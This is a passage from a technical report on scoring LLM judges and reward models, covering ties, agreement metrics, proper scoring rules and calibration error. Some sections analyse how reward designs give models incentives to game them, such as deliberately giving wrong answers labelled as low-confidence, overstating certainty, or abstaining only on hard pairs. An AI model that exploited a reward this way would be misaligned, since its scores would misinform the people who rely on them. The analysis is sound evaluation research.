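GPT-5.5's results also show how acc_eq can mislead someone choosing a prompt. On pairs with identical content, where one answer merely displayed citations, an ordinary prompt produced the correct tie only 14.2% of the time and a strict one always did. If a test mixed these pairs with moderate-gap pairs, the mix would determine which prompt scored higher. The strict prompt, which misses real gaps, would get the higher acc_eq if more than about 53% of the pairs had identical content. Otherwise, the ordinary prompt would, even though it rewards displayed citations.

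Adding obvious errors to the test wouldn't reveal the problem, since the judges' accuracy on those stayed at 93% or higher. The judges did better with a two-step procedure, in which they first summarized each answer in fixed fields without its citations, then compared the summaries. All three picked the complete answer in 97–100% of the moderate-gap comparisons and never preferred the weaker one. The procedure costs more than five times as much. Its first step also records missing support, so that step may already do much of the judging. Still, the improvement suggests that the judges could detect the gap and that the single-step prompts led them not to report it.

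### Choosing among finished judges

Two judges can be equally good at picking the better response and still get very different grades. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models grade pairs of responses separately and compared the resulting order with GPT-4's preferences. On a scale from 1 to 5, their figures for two of the models imply the following:

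| Judge | Right order | Tie | Wrong order | Right when it picks a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 40.9% | 47.1% | 12.0% | 77% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 78% |

Qwen3 leads Phi-4 by 11.5 percentage points if ties earn nothing and by 4 if they earn half a point. Phi-4 leads if ties earn more than about 0.76 of a point. A developer who chooses between these judges by agreement score is therefore mostly choosing how often the judge ties. The tie rate also depends on the grading scale. With grades from 1 to 10, Phi-4's falls to about 40%.

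Developers do select judges by agreement scores. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges with a method called *J1* and chose among them by overall accuracy on RewardBench. They didn't measure whether this favored a particular way of handling ties, so any such effect remains an inference.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) makes a different objection to selecting by agreement, arguing that close pairs dominate the score even though they matter little for a final ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts on a pair differ by the gap in strength between the items. That gap is 0.20 if people prefer one item 55% of the time and 2.94 if they prefer it 95% of the time. A wrong verdict on the second pair is therefore about fifteen times as strong as evidence against the judge as a wrong verdict on the first, but agreement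 counts both errors equally.

They support the argument with simulated judges that all match 60% of human choices but make their errors on different pairs. The more errors fall on pairs with large gaps, the worse the judge's final ranking. However, these judges could hardly exist. A judge that makes all its errors on large gaps has to match people's choices on every close pair, where those choices are nearly random, and no judge could do that without seeing the votes.

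Comparing two judges gives a different result. Suppose people prefer one item 55% of the time on half the pairs and 95% of the time on the rest. A judge that orders the 95% pairs correctly and guesses on the others matches 72.5% of individual votes, while a judge that orders the 55% pairs correctly and guesses on the others matches 52.5%. Agreement with individual votes clearly favors the first judge, which will produce the better ranking.

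The argument is stronger when labels are reliable. If the label is always the more popular item, as it would be with a very large number of voters, both judges agree with 75% of the labels. Adding voters therefore gives close pairs more influence on which judge scores higher.

Brocai and Becker also tested six small language models on 200 school texts, which teachers had ranked by readability, and 200 student essays. They measured consistency, meaning whether a judge gave the same verdict when the two texts swapped places, rather than agreement with human verdicts. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, consistency on the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the quality of the judge's final ranking. The correlation was 0.56 for all pairs and 0.25 for the closest quarter. With only 12 points, 0.56 is compatible with anything from almost no relationship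 to a strong one, so this isn't good evidence that overall consistency is uninformative.

On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, but their final rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. If an evaluator treats a changed verdict as a tie and gives ties no credit, Gemma can't score above 22%, however well it ranks. This would be a serious mistake when ranking many texts, since the verdicts Gemma kept are enough to place them roughly. It would matter less when comparing two similar chatbots, because nearly every pair may be close.

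### Training judges on agreement

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on about 22,000 pairs in which they had deliberately made one response worse. In the mathematics pairs, for example, the rejected response had a wrong final answer. All the labels are therefore strict. The judge writes out its reasoning and names a winner, and it receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at each pair and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

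Another version grades each response from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. It earns 1 if the better response gets the higher grade, so equal grades earn nothing. This is a tie credit of 0, under which a judge should never tie. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did tie much less often on two benchmarks, PPE Correctness and JudgeBench:

| Benchmark | Stage | Right | Tie | Wrong | Right when it picks a side |
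|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | before | 42.9% | 25.1% | 32.0% | 57% |
| PPE Correctness | after | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 59% |
| JudgeBench | before | 46.3% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 63% |
| JudgeBench | after | 57.7% | 8.0% | 34.3% | 63% |

The share of correct orderings rose by 11 percentage points on both benchmarks, but the share of wrong ones also rose, by 5 points on PPE Correctness and 7.5 on JudgeBench. With half credit for ties, the gain shrinks to about 3 points on PPE Correctness and 2 on JudgeBench. With a tie credit of 0.7, it disappears on PPE Correctness and becomes a loss on JudgeBench. The judge probably became more skilled, since it kept its accuracy while picking sides on pairs that it used to tie, which are presumably harder. But most of the reported improvement comes from tying less, as expected under this reward. Without a second judge trained with a different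 tie credit, the experiment can't show that the reward caused the drop in ties.

In one part of the study, which isolates the effect of the reward, training shifted the judge toward the behavior that earned points. The judges that compare responses directly often changed their verdict when the order of the responses changed. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one version that earned a point for each correct verdict and another that earned a point only if the verdict was correct in both orders. On PPE Correctness, the second version changed its verdict on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 36.8% for the first. It was right in both orders more often (43.9% vs. 39.1%) but slightly less accurate in a single order (58.4% vs. 59.2%).

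The reward can also change how far apart a model's scores are. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for generated and edited images. They first rewarded it with the Bradley–Terry probability that its scores gave to the preferred image. The scores drifted toward opposite ends of the scale, because widening the gap in the preferred image's favor always increased the reward.

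They attribute the drift to the Bradley–Terry objective, but using the probability itself as the reward matters too. That reward equals 1 minus the absolute loss, so it too favors claiming certainty over honestly reporting 70%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training uses the logarithm of the probability, so the optimal gap between scores is finite whenever people disagree.

Bai and colleagues instead gave a fixed reward once the gap exceeded a set margin, which removes the incentive to widen it further. But a gap just above the margin gets the same reward on a nearly even pair as on a clear one, so this reward doesn't make the gap reflect the model's confidence either.

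### What correctness rewards do to stated confidence

The best experiments on confidence come from question answering, where the reward has the same form as a judge's: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require several pieces of evidence, some of which they had removed. One version earned only the correctness reward. Another also stated a confidence q and lost points according to the Brier score:

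reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Calibration error below is the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into groups by confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | .53 | 53.3% | .40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | .37 | 53.9% | .46 |
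| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | .03 | 56.2% | .21 |

The correctness reward made calibration worse only on the six other datasets. Calibration error fell on the kind of question used in training, but apparently only because more answers were right. The model's calibration error and Brier score there both equaled its error rate of .37, as they would for a model that always claims to be certain. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated calibration error on these questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also greatly reduced calibration error on unfamiliar questions, but only to .21.

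The correctness-only version didn't state its confidence during training, so the reward gave it no reason to be honest or dishonest about it. The incentive is stronger when a model's probabilities for the options also determine how often it picks them. Let p_k be the probability of option k, and let d_k be 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not. A reward of 1 or 0 then raises the probability of the correct option, and on an uncertain question this favors putting everything on the likeliest option. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that answers multiple-choice questions with probabilities, subtracts p_k from the reward for picking option k. The average training step then follows

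Σ p_k (d_k − p_k) ∇log p_k = −∇ ½ Σ (p_k − d_k)²,

where ∇ is the rate of change with the model's parameters. The right-hand side lowers half the Brier score, so a small change to the reward turns an incentive for certainty into an incentive for honest probabilities. In tests on tasks close to the training data, calibration error was .129 with this reward and .149 with ordinary supervised training. That comparison doesn't isolate the subtraction, since the two training methods differ in other ways.

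Combining correctness with a proper score can also go wrong. If an answer has a chance p of being correct and the model reports that chance honestly, the reward used by Damani and colleagues averages p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving its likeliest answer. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the average becomes

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p),

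which is −0.07 at p = 0.6. An answer that is sure to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, gets 0. The model can therefore gain by deliberately giving a bad answer and admitting that it is bad.

For a judge, that bad answer could be a tie. If all the labels are strict, "tie, 0% confident" earns 0 under the logarithmic version. Naming the likelier side earns less than that on average whenever the judge is less than about 65% sure of it, so the judge would abstain on close pairs even though nobody meant to reward ties. Under the Brier version, naming the likelier side is always better.

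In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed deliberate wrong answers of this kind on practical datasets when the reward allowed them, while rewards designed to prevent them did so. They also compared several proper rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees, and the trained models tended to err in the direction penalized less. These experiments used questions with definite answers. When a judge is trained on human preferences, the labels may vary between raters, so a calibrated confidence could express how many people would agree rather than how likely the judge is to be right.

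### The tie rule that nobody varied

None of these experiments trains the same judge under different tie credits. In the closest one, Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts to the reward for correct ones. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points on the two PPE benchmarks and RewardBench. It changed more on smaller tests, falling by 6.3 points on one with 205 pairs and rising by 2.9 points on another with 350.

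The theory predicts little change. The judge could only choose A or B, so replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with 1 and −1 rescales the reward without changing which verdict is best. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average and usually divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which cancels the rescaling. If the judge had been able to report a tie for 0 points, the −1 penalty would have raised the credit for a tie from 0 to 1/2, on a scale where a wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct one earns 1.

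*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* mentions that a judge's options can include "tie" or "unclear", but it too trains judges to choose only between A and B. A direct test would be to train copies of one judge on the same pairs with different tie credits, say 0, 0.5 and 0.7, then check which pairs each copy calls ties. With strict labels, the 0.7 copy should call a tie when it is less than 70% sure. It might not learn this cutoff precisely, because a tie at 69% confidence earns only 0.01 points more than a strict verdict, which may be too small a difference to affect training.

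*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 has replaced its separate reward models with the model under training, which judges by written criteria. The paper surveys reports on such systems and finds none that states whether the judge's scores are calibrated. It adds that the Kimi K2 report leaves finer handling of calibrated uncertainty to future work.

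## Scoring stated probabilities instead of verdicts

A verdict of "A", "B" or "tie" can't fully express most beliefs. In the "likely tie" example, the judge gives A 30%, a tie 68% and B 2%. One score rewards the verdict "tie" and another rewards "A", but either verdict leaves out some of this information. A judge that reports all three probabilities doesn't have to choose between them. Football forecasters already report probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the rules for scoring their forecasts apply to judges unchanged.

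### Getting probabilities from a judge

Evaluators commonly get probabilities from a judge by asking it how confident it is, reading the probability the model assigns to each possible answer before it outputs one, or running it many times and counting its answers. None of these methods necessarily gives the probability that the judge is right. A judge that always picks the longer response will pick it in 50 runs out of 50, even if people prefer the shorter one.

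*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared several methods on pairs from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, after removing ties. Its own method takes the judge's probability for A twice, once with the responses in each order, and averages the two. If a judge gives A a 95% chance when A comes first and a 15% chance when it comes second, the average is 55%, so a strong preference for whichever response comes first is turned into uncertainty about which is better.

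The AUC here is the chance that a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one, so .50 means that confidence is uninformative. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the AUC was .45 for confidence the judge stated in words, .70 for answer probabilities in one order, and .78 for the average of both orders. Stated confidence scored between .45 and .50 for all four models on all three benchmarks, so asking these judges how sure they were gave no useful information. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

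### Getting probabilities from reward scores

The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for ties. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe two classic extensions that do. Let g be A's reward minus B's. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(−g))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(g))

and assigns the remaining probability to a tie. The idea is that a rater who perceives a difference smaller than some threshold, log ν, calls a tie. The Davidson model, from 1970, makes the three probabilities proportional to

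exp(g/2) for A, ν for a tie, exp(−g/2) for B.

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible (ν = 1 for Rao–Kupper, ν = 0 for Davidson). If we set ν so that an even pair has a one-in-three chance of a tie, a gap of 2 in A's favor gives probabilities for A, tie and B of (.79, .15, .06) under Rao–Kupper and (.67, .24, .09) under Davidson.

Both models make a tie most likely when the gap is zero and apply a single ν to every pair, which is too rigid for the beliefs in this report. Under the Davidson model, the contested pair (.45, .10, .45) needs a ν of 0.22, the open pair (.40, .35, .25) needs 1.1, and the likely tie needs 8.8. Ameli and colleagues found a similar problem in Chatbot Arena votes, where fitting either model's ties left errors above 10%. When they let ν vary between pairs, combining a contribution from each chatbot, the errors fell by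 two orders of magnitude. A reward model could do something similar with a second output that predicts how likely raters are to call a tie on a given prompt. This seems promising because Tang and colleagues found that the type of query predicts draws better than the difference in ratings does.

Most preference datasets have no ties because raters had to pick a side. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that if raters follow the Rao–Kupper model and settle ties by a coin flip, Bradley–Terry training underestimates the reward gaps between responses. For example, with ν = 5 and a true gap of 1 in favor of response A, A has a 35% chance of winning and a 58% chance of tying. After the coin flips, A gets 35% + 29% = 64% of the labels, and the learned gap is 0.58.

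Liu and colleagues call this a bias and propose a correction. Whether to apply it depends on the labels the model has to predict. On a benchmark that also forces raters to choose, 64% is the correct probability, but the corrected gap of 1 would give 73% under the Bradley–Terry formula. The correction makes sense only with a formula that allows ties.

### Three proper scores applied to one belief

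Three strictly proper scores are in common use for three ordered outcomes. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) reports versions of all three for football. Lower is better for each:

- The logarithmic score is −log of the probability that the judge gave to the actual label.
- The Brier score, in its original form, adds up the squared errors of all three probabilities.
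- The ranked probability score puts the labels in the order A, tie, B. It averages two squared errors, one for the probability of A and one for the probability of "A or tie".

According to *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018), Epstein introduced the ranked score in 1969, and Murphy proved in the same year that it is strictly proper.

The table shows the expected penalties for a judge whose belief is the likely tie:

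| Report (A, tie, B) | Logarithmic | Brier | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (.30, .68, .02) | .70 | .447 | .115 |
| Hedged (.32, .50, .18) | .85 | .506 | .128 |
| Overcommitted (.05, .94, .01) | 1.03 | .577 | .146 |
| Certain of a tie (0, 1, 0) | infinite | .640 | .160 |

The honest report has the lowest penalty in every column, and the same would be true for any other belief.

Proper scores can rank imperfect reports differently. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) explains that the ranked score, unlike the other two, uses the order of the outcomes. It treats a tie as lying between A and B, so when the label is A or B, it penalizes probability on a tie less than probability on the opposite side. Suppose labels on a pair follow the contested belief, (.45, .10, .45). One judge wrongly expects A and reports (.80, .10, .10). Another wrongly expects a tie and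 reports (.15, .70, .15). The first judge has the better Brier score, .83 to 1.13, and the better logarithmic score, 1.37 to 1.74, but the second has the better ranked score, .34 to .37.

The ranked score's preference is reasonable if a tie means that two responses are equally good, since "equal" lies between "A better" and "B better". It is harder to defend if raters are split over which response is better and almost none of them think the two are equal. An evaluator who isn't sure what the ties in a dataset mean would probably be safer with the Brier score.

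*Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) calls the logarithmic score local because it depends only on the probability of the label that occurred. The score also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. Dimitriadis and colleagues give an example from a contest to predict solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (.184 to .193) but an infinite logarithmic score, because it had ruled out something that happened. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin".

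An evaluator who estimates a judge's probabilities from repeated runs can easily record certainty the judge doesn't have. If the judge picks A in 70% of runs, five runs will all give A about 17% of the time, and the evaluator would then record a 100% chance. The Brier score penalizes this error less harshly, but sampling noise still raises the expected penalty. With n runs, a 70% belief has an expected penalty of .21 + .21/n on the 0-to-1 Brier scale. Five runs give .252, slightly worse than ignoring the judge and always reporting 50%, while 50 runs give .214.

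### Why partial credit isn't enough

A score can give partial credit for near misses and still reward overstated confidence. In the earlier example of a 70% belief, claiming certainty cut the expected absolute error from .42 to .30. Absolute error and the Brier score both vary smoothly with the report, but only the Brier score gives the lowest expected penalty for reporting 70%.

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) introduces *Soft Pairwise Accuracy*, which the translation workshop adopted in 2024 to judge how well metrics rank whole translation systems. Ordinary pairwise accuracy measures only whether the metric and the human raters score the same system higher. Soft Pairwise Accuracy also measures how closely the metric's confidence in the difference matches the raters' confidence.

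They measure sureness with a permutation test. They pool the scores of two systems' translations, randomly reassign each sentence's two scores to the systems, and repeat this 1,000 times. The significance level is the share of reshuffles in which the first system leads by at least as much as it really did. It is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and .5 if the two are indistinguishable. With h for the level calculated from human scores and m for the level from the metric's scores, each pair of systems earns

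1 − |h − m|.

Three invented cases show how this differs from ordinary accuracy:

| Human level h | Metric level m | Pairwise accuracy | Soft Pairwise Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | .40 | 1 | .61 |
| .45 | .01 | 1 | .56 |
| .45 | .55 | 0 | .90 |

In the last case, neither the human judgments nor the metric's scores clearly separate the two systems, but ordinary accuracy gives the metric no points because the humans slightly prefer one system and the metric scores the other slightly higher.

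The formula uses an absolute difference, so a metric's developer maximizes the expected score by reporting the median of their probability distribution for h. Whether that is a good incentive depends on why h is uncertain. Suppose first that the only uncertainty is which sentences the raters see. If the two systems are equal, h is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A metric with m = .5 then gets .75 on average, and one with m = 0 gets .50, so the score rewards reporting no difference. If the first system is better by one standard error of the human study, the median of h is .16. That is also the chance that the study will favor the wrong system, at least when the scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the score again rewards an honest probability.

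Now suppose the human study is large enough to settle the question, and the developer simply doesn't know which system people prefer, but gives the first one a 70% chance. Then h will be close to 0 or close to 1, and we are back to a yes-or-no label. Setting m at .30 earns about .58 on average, while setting it at 0 earns about .70. So Soft Pairwise Accuracy rewards a metric for reflecting the noise in the human study but not for reflecting its own ignorance, and the second incentive gets worse as human studies grow. Squaring the difference, as the Brier score does, would fix this. (Pairwise Difference Pearson, the correlation of score differences, avoids the trap because it is built on squares and products.)

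A metric that consistently favors longer translations will have a level m near 0 or 1 on most pairs of systems, because its preference holds in every reshuffle. The test shows that this preference isn't due to the particular sentences used, but the preference may still be wrong.

The soft score still has practical advantages over ordinary accuracy. On six datasets from 2022 and 2023, it found on average 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics and sorted them into 40% more distinct groups. In the 2022 English–German data, ordinary accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, including a five-way tie, because 14 systems form only 91 pairs. The soft score gave all 21 metrics different scores. It was also more stable when Thompson and colleagues left out some of the systems or sentences. These results are evidence that the soft score is less noisy, but not evidence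 about incentives, since a score that ranked metrics by the speed of their code would also be stable and separate them well.

### Calibration error can reward an uninformative judge

For judges that state probabilities, researchers often report *expected calibration error*, the measure used earlier for the question-answering models. It groups similar predictions into bins and averages the gaps between stated probability and actual frequency across the bins.

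Calibration error is not a proper score. If the evaluator shuffles the order of the responses, A will be the better one about half the time, so a judge that always gives A a 50% chance has a calibration error of almost exactly zero, even though it gives the evaluator no information about which response is better. An honest judge with more information can't beat zero and will usually do slightly worse, because its bins contain some noise.

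The same can happen with confidence in a verdict. Suppose two judges are both right on 80% of pairs. The first always claims 80% confidence. The second claims 95% on half the pairs, where it is right 92% of the time, and 70% on the other half, where it is right 68% of the time. The first judge has a calibration error of 0 and the second has .025. But the second judge is more useful, because its confidence levels show which verdicts most need checking. It also has the better Brier score, .146 compared with .160.

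In Badshah and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-70B on Chatbot Arena, stated confidence had a calibration error of .073 and an AUC of .47, while the average of answer probabilities in both orders had a calibration error of .112 and an AUC of .74. Someone choosing by calibration error would pick stated confidence despite its lower AUC.

Calibration error is still useful for diagnosis if it appears next to something that measures information. Dimitriadis and colleagues split any proper score into three parts:

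average penalty = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the penalty for always reporting the overall frequency. Discrimination is how much the forecasts would reduce that penalty if they were ideally recalibrated, and miscalibration is the penalty added because they were not. The second judge above has miscalibration of .0007, discrimination of .0144 and uncertainty of .16. The first judge has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination.

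### How well calibrated reward models are

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration for the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the Ties domain, so every prompt had one correct response and three wrong ones. The natural extension of Bradley–Terry to four responses, called the Plackett–Luce model, gives response i a chance of being the best equal to

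exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4)).

(Their appendix writes the formula with plain rewards instead of exponentials. This is presumably shorthand, because Bradley–Terry rewards can be negative, and adding a constant to all of them shouldn't change the probabilities.)

The better calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strong but not perfect, and stronger in the Focus and Safety domains than in math and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues conclude that calibration measures an aspect of quality that accuracy doesn't.

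I would read the correlation more cautiously, because part of it may be automatic. Their calibration error pools the predictions for all four responses. If a model's rewards are so far apart that it always gives its favorite nearly 100%, the pooled error is half the model's error rate, or .05 for a model that is right 90% of the time and .15 for one that is right 70% of the time. Among very overconfident models, then, calibration error depends only on accuracy. A model that gives every response 25% has a calibration error of zero, even though it is no better than guessing. A Brier or logarithmic score on the same probabilities would avoid both problems.

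Thies and colleagues also prove that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on larger sets. In one example, every ranking of three responses a, b and c is equally likely. A model assigns a one-in-three chance to a > b > c, the same to c > b > a, and splits the rest evenly among the other four rankings. Its probability for every pair is 50%, which is correct. But it gives b only a one-in-six chance of being the best, when the true chance is one in three. An evaluator who plans to use a model to pick the best of several responses should therefore test its probabilities on that task.

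*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model trained to give each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The chance that A wins is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. The model is trained only on strict labels, but its output also includes a chance of a tie, which is the chance that the two ratings are equal. In the earlier example, where A has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and B has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, the probabilities are .64 for A winning, .36 for a tie and 0 for B winning.

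This calculation assumes that the two ratings are independent, which can understate the judge's confidence. Suppose a judge assigns equal probability to a strict and a lenient reading of the criteria. It rates A and B at 7 and 6 on the strict reading, and at 9 and 8 on the lenient one. A is rated higher on both readings, but drawing the two ratings separately gives A only a 75% chance of the higher rating.

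On RewardBench data, the paper reports calibration errors of 26.7% for the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 10.6% after this training and 5.2% after further training with labels for good, normal and bad responses. These errors are for sorting single responses into those three levels, not for the pairwise probabilities. Accuracy on the same task rose from 70% to 91%, which probably explains some of the fall in calibration error.

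Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on 186,000 examples of how users reacted to a chatbot's answers, sorted into four levels of satisfaction, and then tested it on pairs of answers. To turn score gaps into probabilities, they fitted an S-shaped curve with two parameters on half of a benchmark and measured calibration on the other half. The calibration error was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model given the same curve fitting and test. Verdicts were also more accurate when the gap was larger, with accuracy rising from under 80% on all pairs to 87% on the half with the largest gaps.

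### Judges that may decline to answer

Some users want verdicts that are right at least 90% of the time rather than a probability for every pair. They are willing to send the remaining pairs to people, and *SCOPE* is a method for choosing which ones to send.

It starts from a set of pairs with known labels. The user picks the highest acceptable error rate, α, and the method looks for a cutoff on the judge's uncertainty such that, among the n labelled pairs the judge would answer, the number of wrong verdicts is at most

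αn − 1.

With α = .10, the judge may get 9 wrong out of 100 answered pairs, or 4 out of 50. The −1 allows for the possibility that the next pair is an error. If several cutoffs qualify, the method uses the one at which the judge answers the most pairs. If none qualifies, the judge answers nothing. Badshah and colleagues prove that the error rate among answered pairs is then at most α, provided that new pairs are *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. In their experiments with α = .10, the actual error rates were between .097 and .099.

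The guarantee covers only answered pairs, so it needs to be reported with *coverage*, the share of pairs that the judge answers. On MT-Bench with α = .10, Qwen2.5-7B answered 25% of pairs and Llama-3.1-70B answered 54%, but their error rates were nearly identical, so the two judges would look equally good on error rate alone. With α = .05, Qwen answered 1.8%, or about 18 of the 1,000 test pairs. Selecting judges by error rate alone would also reward them for answering only the easiest pairs, as tau-13 does.

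The guarantee is also an average, so it can hide poor verdicts near the cutoff. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on 10.6% of all pairs and met the 10% target by declining fewer than 2% of them. By my calculation, it would have been wrong on roughly half of the pairs it declined, so its error rate was probably close to half on the pairs just inside the cutoff too. A company that loses money on every wrong verdict might do better to send those borderline pairs to people. The fee for strict verdicts described earlier would do that, because accuracy on easy pairs doesn't offset errors on hard ones.

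The guarantee also doesn't cover pairs that people consider equal, because the experiments exclude human ties. It would fail if the new pairs were harder than the labelled ones. Ties and harder pairs are both likely when a developer compares two versions of the same chatbot.

### Are probabilities worth the trouble?

The most practical objection is that a judge's probabilities may be poor. Stated confidence was useless in Badshah and colleagues' tests, and answer probabilities are often overconfident. But a proper score reveals these problems, which accuracy hides, and poor probabilities can improve, as they did when researchers added a Brier term to a model's training reward. Judges that can give only a verdict can be scored on the same scale, because Resin shows that the Brier score of an all-or-nothing report is twice its error rate. He also proves that honesty is still the best strategy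 when a judge reports only its most likely label and that label's probability, if the evaluator divides the rest equally among the other labels. With three labels, "A, 60%" would count as (.60, .20, .20).

A second objection is that proper scores mix two abilities. A judge that is right on 75% of pairs and always claims to be certain gets a Brier penalty of .25. A judge that is right on 70% and always says 70% gets a penalty of .21. The second judge scores better, although the first is the better choice for anyone who only wants the better response. I think this objection is correct but limited, and it is a good reason to report accuracy as well, or to split the score into miscalibration and discrimination.

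Defenders of accuracy can argue that a model shouldn't lose points for miscalibration because it is easy to repair. An evaluator can fit a rising curve, which needs only two parameters, to map a reward model's gaps to probabilities without changing any verdict, as Peng and colleagues did. For strict labels this is a strong argument, and a fair comparison would recalibrate every model on separate data before scoring it. Even then, the score would penalize a model that has larger gaps on the pairs it gets wrong than on the pairs it gets right. Accuracy ignores this flaw, and a rising curve can't correct it. With tied labels, recalibration can do less, because the gap is one number and a belief about A, tie and B takes two. For example, no curve can turn a gap of zero into (.45, .10, .45) on one pair and (.05, .90, .05) on another.

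A program that keeps the best of 16 responses needs only their order, so pairwise accuracy or best-of-n accuracy suits it well. Other users act only if the probability passes some threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe how every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted average of simple scores, each of which checks only whether the probability is on the right side of one threshold. Accuracy uses a single threshold, 50%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the logarithmic score gives extra weight to those near 0% and 100%. A company that will replace its chatbot only if the new one is at least 70% likely to be better needs a judge that does well at the 70% threshold, which accuracy doesn't test. If one judge does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is the better choice for all of these users, and they don't have to agree on which proper score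 to use.
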